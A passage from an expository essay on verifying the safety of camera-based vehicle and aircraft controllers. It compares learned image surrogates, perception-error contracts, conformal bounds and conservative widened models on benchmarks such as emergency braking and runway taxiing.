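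Geng and colleagues also tried to account for the difference between the surrogate and the system it replaces, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. They start the original system and the surrogate from the same randomly chosen state, let both run, and record the largest deviation between the two. They repeat this many times and sort the deviations. With 99 pairs of runs, for example, the 95th smallest deviation is an upper bound on the next pair's deviation with at least 95% probability, provided that the next pair's starting state comes from the same distribution. Widening the final reachable set by this bound turns a statement about the surrogate into a probabilistic statement about the original.

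They tested this on three small simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to keep a pole within 12° of upright. Of the groups of starting states from which the cart succeeded in simulation, the method certified 85% without the statistical bound and only 13% with it. The share fell this far because the bound was 0.093, or about 5° when applied to the pole's angle, which used up almost half of the 12° allowance. For a swinging pendulum the share fell from 93% to 65%, and for a small car climbing a hill it barely changed, from 96% to 94%. How much the share falls when the method allows for the surrogate's errors depends on how fast the system amplifies them.

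The "real" system in these experiments was a simulator in which the state determines the image, so dropping the latent inputs excluded no possible images. On the taxiing benchmark, dropping them would mean fixing whether the image shows a dash or a gap in each state, and the proof would be tighter because it covered fewer images. A later version of the paper by Geng and colleagues restricts its certificates to the surrogate loop, leaves the statistical transfer to future work, and acknowledges that the surrogate may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes of light.

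### Inputs that an engineer can measure

Akinwande and colleagues restore the latent inputs but give them a physical meaning. They recorded 13,056 frames from 240 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, along with the car's distance from an obstacle, its speed and the altitude of the sun. Then they trained a surrogate to reproduce each frame from those three values. The only latent input is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°.

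The surrogate turns the state into a coarse map of 4 by 4 points and doubles its resolution three times to reach 32 by 32. The sun's altitude, z, enters only near the end. For each layer h of the map, the surrogate computes

(1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

where γ(z) and β(z) change in proportion to z, apart from a constant. It then does the same to the finished image. The effect of z is to strengthen, weaken or shift a whole layer at once. This affects the appearance of the scene, while its geometry remains tied to the state. Standard verifiers can already handle the other operations, and the product of γ(z) and h is easy to bound once one has a range for each factor.

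This makes the guarantee more meaningful. An operator can check a condition such as "for every altitude of the sun from the horizon to overhead" by looking out of the window, whereas "for all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8" means nothing to them. Stating the conditions in physical terms also makes omissions visible. Akinwande and colleagues say that lighting and weather affect the camera in this task, but the surrogate's inputs do not include rain or fog.

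A stated range identifies the conditions that the surrogate is supposed to depict, but the surrogate may depict some of them badly. If low sun produces a glare that the surrogate never learned to reproduce, the proof for "0° to 90°" can still succeed without accounting for that glare.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

The hardest published test of these methods is an emergency-braking problem that Cai and colleagues introduced. A car approaches a stationary vehicle and has to stop before hitting it. One network estimates the distance, d, from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network chooses a braking command, u, between 0 and 1, from that estimate and the true speed, v. This happens 20 times a second, and the state then changes as follows:

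next d = d − 0.05 v

next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

The grid divides distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. No controller could stop the car in time from nearly a third of them, since even full braking from 30 m/s takes about 57 m. So most of the cells that verifiers report as unsafe are unsafe because of the brakes, not the camera.

Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with a GAN that has four latent inputs. They first rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step, as in the taxiing work, but could not prove any cell safe, even with the car moving slowly almost 60 m from the obstacle. They proved 384 cells safe by treating two steps as one calculation, and 2,669 by treating three as one. Simulation found crashes in 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 stayed unresolved. Running the controller less often reduced the unresolved share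 to 7.4% at ten times a second and 3.5% at five, although the car braked slightly worse.

Akinwande and colleagues worked on the same problem, with the same GAN, using a longer sequence of methods. Their program first simulates 5,000 runs from each cell and sets aside any cell with a run that ends in a crash. For the rest, it calculates reachable sets forwards in time, splitting a cell into smaller pieces if the result is too loose. If that also fails, it treats several steps as one. Finally, it works backwards from the collision, trying to show that no state in the forward reachable set at some intermediate step can lead to a collision in the time that remains.

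| Images | Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | GAN | earlier (three steps) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | GAN | new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | sun-altitude surrogate | new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure settled every cell of the grey version. Forward calculation proved 2,208 cells safe, tightening and splitting added 551, combined steps added only 3, and the backward analysis added 3,774. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) went on cells that the earlier verifier had left open.

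The colour result is less complete than the grey one, mainly because the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the job would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also replaced the network that estimates distance with a simpler one, because the original uses attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part and which verifiers can bound only loosely. Cai and colleagues had already verified a colour version with attention, proving 5,707 cells safe, but their controller ran at ten images a second instead of twenty.

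Cai and colleagues trained the GAN with latent inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose values typically lie between −2 and 2, but the grey result covers only latent inputs within ±0.01. Four random draws would all fall within that range about four times in a billion. Unless the generator hardly responds to its latent inputs, the proof covers a tiny part of what it can generate and is in practice close to a proof about one picture per distance. "No unresolved cells" means that the verifier reached a result for every cell, but only for latent inputs in this narrow range.

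### What a similarity score leaves open

Akinwande and colleagues compared the surrogates with simulator frames held out of their own training set. Their main score, structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, here 7 by 7 pixels. Identical images score 1. On the road scene, the GAN averaged 0.449 in grey and the new type of surrogate 0.713. In colour, they averaged 0.489 and 0.823. The GANs roughly reproduced the scene's overall brightness but not its structure. On the simpler runway scene, the small GAN of Katz and colleagues scored 0.849 and the best new surrogate 0.904.

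The comparison somewhat favours the new surrogates. The colour surrogate received the sun's true altitude for each frame, whereas the GANs generated one image with their latent inputs set to the middle of the range. The braking frames also came from the same set of simulated drives as the colour surrogate's training data, while the GANs' training data is unpublished. Still, the differences in the braking scene are large, and these advantages probably don't explain all of them.

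The most thorough proof, the complete grey result in the table, is for the GAN that scored 0.449. Its images are less faithful than those of the surrogate, which scored 0.713.

Even a much higher score would be weak evidence of containment, because the score is an average. The braking scores average over 2,487 frames. If the colour surrogate scored zero on one frame instead of its usual 0.823, the average would fall by only about 0.0003, yet containment depends on such frames. The score also averages over each image, so a few wrong pixels barely change it, even if they contain the obstacle. At 60 m, a stationary car takes up only a small part of an image 32 pixels wide.

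An imperfect score does not show that containment fails, either, because the surrogate may blur a tree that the controller ignores. A test of containment would check, for each held-out frame, whether the braking command it produces lies within the range the surrogate allows in that state, and would count the exceptions. Akinwande and colleagues come closer to this by plotting the distance the perception network estimates from real and generated frames. But their plots show only the median and the middle half of the estimates, and accidents are more likely to come from estimates outside that range.

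### Rich enough to be faithful, small enough to verify

A surrogate has to reproduce everything in the image that could change the controller's behaviour, yet be simple enough for a verifier to bound everything it does. These demands conflict, and each of the systems above compromises between them. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues recount that the taxiing benchmark became tractable only after its designers shrank both the images and the generator.

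Images account for most of the imprecision in the calculation. Geng and colleagues measured how much wider their reachable sets were than the true ones. On average, between 67% and 78% of the excess came from the surrogate and the controller network, and the rest came from the equations of motion. For large sets of starting states, the share from images was usually well above 80%.

More accurate perception can also be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification procedure for ten GPU-hours on each of three networks that estimate distance. It verified 120 cells with a simple network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with the original attention network. The original network had an average error of 0.17 m, against 0.38 m for the other two, so choosing the network that is easiest to verify would more than double the average error.

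Akinwande and colleagues contend that careful design can ease the trade-off, and their results support this. Their colour surrogate produces better images than the GAN it replaces, with about 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million. The verification problem with the larger GAN did not fit in their processor's memory. Some of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the inefficiency of GANs.

But the improvement came on a scene with one obstacle, one town and one variable condition. Each further condition, such as rain, a dirty lens or a pedestrian, adds at least one input to the surrogate and enlarges the set the verifier has to bound. More state variables also slow verification, and Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially once a system has more than two. A surrogate can currently be both faithful and verifiable for a simple scene, but nobody has shown this for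 a city street.

### From surrogate to simulator to camera

These learned surrogates all imitate a simulator's camera rather than a real one. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs on pictures from CARLA, and Geng and colleagues used the pictures that accompany their simulated tasks. Like the taxiing generator, both therefore have two successive model gaps, one between the surrogate and the simulator and another between the simulator and the camera on an actual vehicle.

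The two gaps differ in kind. The first is between the surrogate and the simulator. Because a simulator is a program, the claim that a surrogate allows every image the simulator can produce is mathematical. Someone could prove it in principle, but simulators are far too large for this to be practical. Researchers can still measure this gap as thoroughly as they like, because a simulator can produce unlimited images with the exact state for each one. All the fidelity figures above, from recall to structural similarity, concern this gap.

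The second gap is the one that matters to passengers. It is much harder to measure, because measuring it requires real photographs taken from known positions in all the conditions the vehicle will meet.

Akinwande and colleagues name training on real photographs as a next step. This would remove the simulator and leave only the gap between the surrogate and the camera. But nobody can photograph every combination of distance, speed and sunlight, so the training set would have fewer images of some conditions than a simulator can provide, and probably the fewest of the dangerous states close to the obstacle.

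Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they measure fidelity empirically and that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Cai and colleagues likewise acknowledge that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. They present surrogate verification as a form of analysis that goes beyond simulation and testing, and this modest description seems right.

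### Transfer of failures and transfer of safety

Akinwande and colleagues write that failures found in learned image models have been shown to transfer to real systems, citing *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026). That experiment used real robots, but it does not show that such failures transfer.

Ward and colleagues worked with a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it from more than 7,000 miles away. They trained a network to predict the robot's next camera images and joint readings, using only recordings of successful runs. The network also outputs an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, and the system raises an alarm when that estimate rises above a threshold. They expect the uncertainty to be high in situations that do not resemble the successful runs.

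They tested the alarm on 16 recorded runs, 7 normal ones and 9 failures, usually a dropped cable. Averaged over repeated choices of threshold, it classified 95% of the failures and 88% of the normal runs correctly. In one case the uncertainty rose steeply shortly before the grippers dropped the cable. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. The network also only recognised failures that had happened on the robot; nobody found a failure in the learned model first and then saw it happen on the robot.

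A proof that failures transfer from the model to reality would be useful, because engineers could search for failures on a computer and repair them before anyone got hurt. It would still be a much weaker result than a proof that safety transfers. A failure transfers only if what happens in the model is also possible in reality. Safety requires the reverse, the containment condition, which holds when everything that is possible in reality also happens in the model.

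A surrogate can reveal many real failures and still miss others. Suppose a runway surrogate depicts low sun accurately. In simulation, glare sends the aircraft to the left, and a test pilot confirms this on a real runway at dawn. Engineers could find and confirm fifty such failures, but the surrogate might still be unable to draw a strip of tape on the tarmac, so it would miss any failure that tape causes.

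## The modular reply: bounding perception error instead of modelling images

Control engineers can object that there is no need to generate pictures, because the steering rule receives only two numbers, the network's estimates of p and θ. As long as those numbers are nearly right, it doesn't matter whether a grey patch was a puddle or a shadow. So one could leave images out of the proof, assume that the estimates stay close to the true values, and prove that the rest of the system is safe under that assumption.

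### Splitting the loop at the estimate

To write this down, divide the controller u into its two parts. The network N turns an image into an estimate of the state, and the steering rule g turns the estimate into a command. Let f stand for the equations of motion, so that f(s, g(e)) is the next state when the true state is s and the estimate is e. For each true state s, let E(s) be a set of tolerable estimates around s. Finally, choose a set of states I that contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state. The system is safe if two conditions hold:

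(1) N(h(s, ξ)) ∈ E(s) for every s in I and every ξ that occurs

(2) f(s, g(e)) ∈ I for every s in I and every e in E(s)

The symbol ∈ means "is in". Condition (1) is that the network's estimate always falls within the tolerated set. Condition (2) is that every tolerated estimate leads to a next state that is still in I. Together they ensure that an aircraft that starts in I is still in I after one step, and therefore after every later step. This is an assume-guarantee rule, in which whoever proves (2) assumes (1), and someone else has to justify (1). A stated bound E used this way is called a perception contract.

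The sensor model h still appears in condition (1), but nobody has to calculate with it. So h can stand for the real camera, and ξ for whatever is in front of the lens.

In the worked example, the box of states had p between 5.0 and 5.2 m and θ between 0° and 0.5°, and the range of steering angles came from an assumption about images. For the same box, we can instead assume that the network's estimates are never wrong by more than 0.5 m in position and 2° in heading. The position estimate then lies between 4.5 and 5.7 m and the heading estimate between −2° and 2.5°, so the steering angle lies between about −5.3° and −2.5°. One step later, the heading error is between −0.27° and 0.38°. The calculation takes a few minutes by hand, whatever the size of the network.

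The bounds also show how accurate the network has to be. If both errors stay at their maximum and push the aircraft the same way, it settles where the steering rule returns zero, at 0.5 + (0.44/0.74) × 2, or about 1.7 m, from the centreline. That is well inside the runway's edge but exceeds Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. Reducing the largest heading error to 1.6° would reduce the distance to 1.45 m.

In the four-variable model, bounding the perception error gives the camera a one-line IN relation like the altimeter's, if the network counts as part of the sensor.

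Condition (1) is also easier to satisfy than containment of images. Tape on the tarmac, for example, breaks the contract only if it moves the network's estimate too far. Engineers can therefore state the assumption without listing the scenes that might occur, but they still need to know something about those scenes to have good reason to believe it.

### Working backwards from the safety requirement

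Somebody has to choose E. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, derived its size from the safety requirement. Their main example is a simulated electric car that has to stay in a lane 4 m wide. A lane-detection network called LaneNet reads colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. The car's software uses its output to estimate the distance from the middle of the lane and the heading relative to it. Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into a grid and did the following for each cell:

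1. They ran the perception software on images with known true states and fitted a linear formula that predicts the estimate from the truth. The predicted estimate, which includes any systematic bias, became the centre of E(s).
2. An optimisation program searched for the estimate nearest to this centre that would make the car's next state violate the requirement. Here the requirement was that the tracking error, which combines distance and heading, never increases.
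3. They set the radius of E(s) just below that distance.

This construction makes every estimate in E(s) safe, so condition (2) holds. Hsieh and colleagues checked the condition again on the controller's C code, because code can differ from the formulas it implements, for instance in how it avoids dividing by zero.

The computation took between 5 and 23 minutes, depending on the grid. The complete proof for the emergency-braking benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours, with images that had less than a hundredth as many pixels. The tasks differ, and the 23 minutes don't include collecting the images, but most of the time saved comes from never passing a set of images through a network.

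The images determined only the centre of each set. The requirement determined its size, so the construction does not ensure that the network's estimates fall inside it. An earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that the method replaces verifying the network with proving that the sets cover its behaviour. It offers statistics instead of a proof.

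The statistic is precision, the fraction of test images for which the estimate falls inside E(s). For the 2022 version, the team rendered at least 300 images per cell, showing roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn. Precision was above 90% in parts of the grid. A standard inequality gives 90% confidence that the true precision in a cell is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured precision, so even a cell with no misses has a lower bound of only 93.8%.

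An exact calculation would raise this to 99.2%, which still allows frequent misses at 20 images a second. The 90% confidence also applies to each cell separately, so on the finest grid, with 160 cells, up to 16 guarantees could be wrong on average.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly, whereas some are more common than others on real roads. A perception error that exceeds the bound also does not necessarily cause a crash.

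Precision was lowest in the middle of the lane, where driving is easiest. A perfectly centred car has a tracking error of zero, so almost any mistake in the estimate makes the error grow, and the safe radius shrinks to almost zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem because a centred car is in no danger. I agree that it is in no danger, but the rule requires condition (1) to hold in every state of I, and a well-steered car spends most of its time near the middle. A weaker requirement that lets the tracking error grow up to some small value would probably fix this.

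Later work developed the idea as perception contracts. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML Enabled Systems* (2023) describes algorithms that learn contracts from a finite set of images, and reports that the contracts generalise well to test images. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to a landing system and contrasts them with "weakest assumptions", which engineers can work out without examining the perception component. A weakest assumption gives whoever builds the network a specification to meet, but it does not show that a particular network meets it.

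### A valid theorem and twelve unsafe runs

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call condition (1) conformance and condition (2) correctness. Their experiment shows what happens when conformance fails in a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The car uses one network to find the lane and another to find the vehicle. The 54 scenarios combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

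All 54 scenarios were safe when the controllers received the true values from the simulator. When they used the networks' estimates instead, the nine scenarios under clear skies were still safe, but all 45 in the five bad-weather settings ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. The team had chosen those five settings to be extreme.

Miao and colleagues then added a correction. Another network, trained on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, produces a set of states that could have led to the current estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were the true one. They proved that the car stays safe if the true state is always in this set. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was missing from the set at some point.

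The theorem was valid, but more than a fifth of the scenarios were still unsafe. On separate test data, the set had contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but each run consists of many estimates, and the theorem's guarantee applies only if the set contains the true state for every one of them. Miao and colleagues point out that any other way of learning the set from data would face the same problem.

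Some tools take the bound as given. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for scenes with several cars or drones. It models a sensor as a function that takes the true states of all the vehicles and returns a set of possible observations. One example adds an error of up to 0.5 m to the positions that a car perceives for other vehicles. The verifier treats a lane change as possible wherever some reading within that range would trigger it. Leaving out images makes this fast. Verse checked a scene with seven cars and exact sensors in 90 seconds on a laptop.

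However, the 0.5 m figure did not come from measurements of any camera. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sensor model does not fully capture how errors in learned perception vary with the state, and that it ignores lighting and weather. They plan to add perception contracts, which would make the bounds more realistic, but somebody would still have to show that the perception system meets those contracts.

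### A bound from recorded errors

Engineers can also start from the errors the network makes instead of those the controller can tolerate. They cannot just use the largest recorded error, because the next one may be larger and they would not know how likely that is. Conformal prediction, which the work on deterministic surrogates used to compare a surrogate with a simulator, gives that probability.

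The calibration errors are n errors from cases where somebody has measured the true state. We assume that these errors and the error from one new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 errors is equally probable. Independent draws from a source that does not change meet this condition.

The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error exactly when it ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1, and the probability of this is k/(n + 1). Ties can only make it higher. For a probability of at least 1 − α, one needs the smallest whole number k for which k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α, which is

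k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration errors and α = 0.01, this gives 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The bound is the 990th smallest error, and a new error stays within it with a probability of at least 99%.

This derivation uses no facts about the network, the camera or the shape of the error distribution, so it works for perception systems that nobody can analyse. The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. For a particular set of 999 errors, the true figure usually lies between about 98.3% and 99.5%.

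### From single images to whole runs

Bounding the error at each step separately is not much use when an aircraft needs many good estimates in a row. Suppose it needs 100, and engineers compute a bound for each that holds with 99% probability. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. That sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the calculation gives no guarantee for the full sequence.

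The true figure depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, about 63% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) contain at least one failure. If all the failures occur in the same few runs, only 1% do.

Stricter bounds at each step would need far more data. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, the engineers would have to limit the probability at each step to 0.01%. With 999 calibration runs, the formula would then set the bound at the 1,000th smallest error, which does not exist. They would need at least 9,999 runs, and even with 9,999, the bound for each step would be the largest error recorded at that step.

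It is better to treat a whole run as one case. With 999 recorded runs of 100 steps each, every run contributes its largest error, and the bound is the 990th smallest of these 999 values. A new run then stays within the bound at all 100 steps with a probability of at least 99%, however its errors depend on one another. The drawback is that 99,900 images count as only 999 cases.

A single bound for the whole run must also cover the places where perception is worst. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the taxiing network's errors at one point along the runway. The errors were unusually large when the aircraft was near an edge and faced away from the centreline, because less of the runway was in view. A verifier using a single bound would have to assume errors that large in the middle of the runway too.

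*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the one on deterministic surrogates, gives each region of the state space its own error bound. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. The method divides the permitted failure probability among the regions, so the union bound adds probabilities over a handful of regions instead of a hundred steps. With seven regions and a total of 5%, for example, each region is allowed a failure probability of about 0.7%.

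A search program chooses the boundaries between regions and can also choose how to divide the 5%. It favours tight bounds in regions that the system visits often or early in the run, since early errors have more time to grow. The reachable-set calculation then uses the bound for whichever region the state is in. The resulting theorem is that an entire run stays inside the computed sets with a probability of at least 95%.

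They tested the method on two simulated systems. Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels. The other is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, so this test provides little evidence about cameras. For each system, they simulated 4,000 runs, used half to choose regions and set the bounds, and tested the bounds on the other half. They compared the results with an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state.

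| System | Bounds vary with | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within bounds | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (camera) | state, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain Car (camera) | time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car (LiDAR) | state, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car (LiDAR) | time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

These figures compare the tightest results for each method. On Mountain Car, the state-dependent bounds made the reachable sets 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, the state-dependent sets were much larger than the time-based ones. On the racing car, the sets shrank by only 0.5%, although the certified distance from the wall rose from about 20 cm to 21 cm.

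The share of test runs within the bounds was close to or above the 95% target, as the theory predicts. But the calibration and test runs came from the same simulator under the same conditions, so they were exchangeable by design. Geng, Waite and colleagues describe the Mountain Car experiment as a test under distribution shift because the network had not seen blurred images in training, but they blurred both the calibration and the test images. The experiment shows that the method can handle a network that performs worse than its developers expected, provided it performed equally badly during calibration. If a camera goes out of focus after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies.

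### The assumption that remains

The modular reply removes the model of images, but it still makes an assumption about the world that no proof can establish, either in condition (1) or in the claim that deployment resembles calibration.

The guarantee can weaken when the system runs in conditions unlike those used for calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate a 99% bound by day, and later one run in ten takes place at night, when nobody has measured the errors. Every night run might exceed the bound, so the guarantee for a run drawn from the new mixture falls to 0.9 × 99%, or about 89%. Engineers can calculate that figure only if they know the share of night runs.

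A bound can be unreliable in a particular condition even if the calibration data properly represents that condition. If 1% of runs take place in fog, both in calibration and in deployment, a 99% bound may fail in nearly every foggy run and still hold in 99% of runs overall. Because the guarantee is an average over all runs, it does not assure passengers in fog of 99% reliability.

The conformal version also loses some of the modularity that made the reply attractive. The steering rule affects which states the aircraft visits, and so which images the network receives. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore recorded their runs with the controller they later verified. An engineer who retunes the steering rule can no longer assume that old and new runs are exchangeable, and may have to calibrate again even if the camera and network are unchanged. A contract that covers every state in I avoids this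 problem but is harder to support with data.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine a proof about a model with a check of how well that model matches the environment where the system will operate. The resulting guarantee adapts to conditions outside the original data. They tested the method on an artificial perception model and on Mountain Car. Their approach seems to be the right direction because it makes the match between model and world part of the stated result. Unlike a purely mathematical method, it requires measurements from the place of deployment.

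### When the trade is a gain

The trade is clearly worth making for an aircraft on a marked runway. Two numbers describe the error, a survey-grade positioning system can measure the true values while the camera runs, and a single estimate outside E(s) refutes the contract.

Contracts are also useful when they fail, because they show where the failure occurs. Hsieh and colleagues plotted precision for every cell of their grid and suggested using such maps to decide the conditions in which a vehicle should be allowed to operate. A failed proof about an image surrogate is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the network, the surrogate or the looseness of the calculation.

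The trade is worse when errors persist. Condition (2) covers any sequence of errors inside E(s), including one that always pushes the same way, so persistent errors are a problem only when they fall outside E(s). Suppose 99% of a car's estimates conform over a half-hour drive. If the other 1% are single images scattered through the drive, the next image usually corrects the steering a twentieth of a second later. If they are consecutive, the car drives for 18 seconds on false information. The percentage is the same in both cases. Scoring whole runs distinguishes them, but it takes many runs to observe such a rare failure even once.

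The problem is also worse when the errors depend on something the state leaves out. The taxiing network's errors, for example, also varied with the time of day and the distance along the runway. Engineers can make E(s) large enough to cover the worst case, but condition (2) may then fail. Or they can set a separate bound for each case, which requires calibration data for each one and an instrument that detects which one applies. Someone also has to think of the cases first, and Miao and colleagues assume that experts will specify the ones that matter most.

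Some perception failures produce no number whose error can be bounded. In one of Miao and colleagues' rain and fog scenes, the network does not detect the vehicle ahead, so there is no distance estimate to compare with the true distance. If E(s) includes the answer "no vehicle", condition (2) requires the car to be safe while its software treats the road as empty, which hardly any useful controller can achieve. Otherwise, condition (1) is false in that scene.

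## What conservative models cover and how they are tested

Another reply is that engineers have to model the camera and its surroundings, but the model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it is wide enough to include what really happens. For example, an engineer may not know exactly how well a road grips the tyres but be confident that the grip lies between two values. If so, a proof that covers every value in that range also covers the true one.

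### What widening gains and costs

The model M, the real system W and the requirement R can each be treated as a set of behaviours. The proof shows that M lies inside R, and the containment condition is that W lies inside M. A wider model, M⁺, allows everything M allows and more. If W is inside M, it is also inside M⁺, and it may be inside M⁺ even if it is not inside M, so widening the model can only help with containment. But the proof must then show that the added behaviours also lie inside R, which can make it harder but never easier.

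For the taxiing aircraft, error bounds of 0.5 m and 2° were slightly too wide to meet Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. Narrowing the first bound to 0.3 m would meet the limit, but the real network's error is less likely to stay within the narrower bound. The error would almost certainly stay within a bound of 9 m, but the aircraft might then leave the runway.

Widening the model too far makes the result uninformative. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour certainly contains the real one, but the verifier will return "inconclusive" for any useful requirement. It may also prove something true but useless, such as that the aircraft stays within 500 m of the centreline.

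A result can also be vacuous because the model is too narrow. Suppose one engineer assumes that braking always reaches at least 6 m/s², another assumes that it never exceeds 4 m/s² in rain, and the proof is about driving in rain. No run satisfies both assumptions, so "every run is safe" is trivially true and the verifier reports success. This mistake is more dangerous than excessive width because it looks like a proof. A simple precaution is to have the verifier produce at least one run that the model allows, or to check that it cannot also prove that the car always crashes.

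### A margin on the wrong variable

The emergency-braking benchmark shows what a conservative margin protects against. In its equations, a car slows at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off, and full braking adds 5.40 m/s², for a total of 7.93 m/s². A car moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 400/15.86, or 25.2 m.

A careful engineer adds two margins, one because the distance estimate may be 1 m too long and one because the car travels another metre in the 50 ms between the controller's checks. So the car must brake fully once the perceived distance falls to 27.2 m. If the estimate is never more than 1 m too long and the brakes deliver 7.93 m/s², the car always stops in time.

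If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping takes 400/8 = 50 m. A car that starts braking 25.2 m from the obstacle reaches it with a squared speed of 400 − 2 × 4 × 25.2 = 198.4, so it hits it at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. Perfect perception would hardly help, because with an exact estimate the car would start braking 27.2 m away and still hit the obstacle at 13.5 m/s.

The two-metre margin allows for perception error and delay. It gives almost no protection against poor grip, because the model treats grip as fixed, or against anything the model omits. For example, the equations have no term for the slope of the road. A 5% downhill gradient reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s² and adds 1.7 m to the stopping distance, which is more than the whole allowance for perception error.

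The engineer can widen the right variable instead, by assuming only a lowest rate of braking:

| Lowest braking assumed (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s (m) | Perceived distance at which the car must brake (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.93 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 68.7 |

The third row covers the wet road, but it requires braking almost twice as early on a dry one. With the last row, nobody could prove any starting state in this benchmark safe at 20 m/s, however good the camera, because the benchmark's distances go up to only 60 m.

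Where the width goes in the equations also matters. Letting the brakes' contribution vary between 1.47 and 5.40 m/s² covers the wet road. Letting the disturbance term ε add up to 3.93 m/s² to the car's acceleration could cover it too, but with the brakes off, the same term would let the car gain speed by itself at 1.4 m/s² on a flat road, and the verifier would have to rule out crashes that cannot happen.

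Akinwande and colleagues do neither. They set the disturbance to zero and take both braking constants from the released benchmark. They define ξ as factors such as lighting and weather, but ξ enters the equation only through the image, so rain could darken the picture without making the road slippery. This simplification is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a claim of "safe in all weathers" would cover only the weather's effect on the image.

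Widening therefore works well for quantities that somebody has written down and can bound. Engineers still need a way to test whether the bounds are wide enough and whether the model leaves something out.

### Enlarging a model until the data fit

One way to test a model is conformance testing, which compares recorded behaviour of the real system with what the model allows. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three versions of increasing strictness. Reachset conformance requires each measurement to lie in the set of values the model can reach at that time step. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole recorded sequence. Simulation conformance also requires that run to reproduce the system's internal states.

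They illustrate the difference with a pendulum that a single disturbance knocks to an angle of a or −a, where it stays for the next measurement. The model can reach both angles at both steps, so a recording of a followed by −a passes the reachset test, although no run of the model produces it. This does not matter for a requirement such as "never more than 10 m from the centreline", because the proof only concerns which states are reachable at each step. Requirements about order, such as "after every alarm, the car stops", need the stricter trace version.

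When a recording falls outside the model, engineers can widen the model until it fits. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains, they can enlarge the sets of allowed disturbances bit by bit until the reachable set contains every measurement. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) treats the task as an optimisation problem, to find the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the data. The usual procedure has three steps:

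1. Engineers choose an ordinary model that makes one prediction, from physics or by fitting it to data.
2. They add an unknown deviation to some of its terms, such as the braking rate or a sensor reading.
3. An optimisation program finds the smallest ranges for these deviations that bring every recorded measurement inside the reachable sets.

In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number, such as how hard a car brakes. Suppose it predicts 7.93 m/s² and recorded stops on a dry test track range from 7.4 to 8.1 m/s². Allowing a deviation of ±0.53 m/s² covers all of those stops. It would not cover a later stop on a wet road at 4 m/s², because the data include no wet stops.

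### Eight stops on a brake test bench

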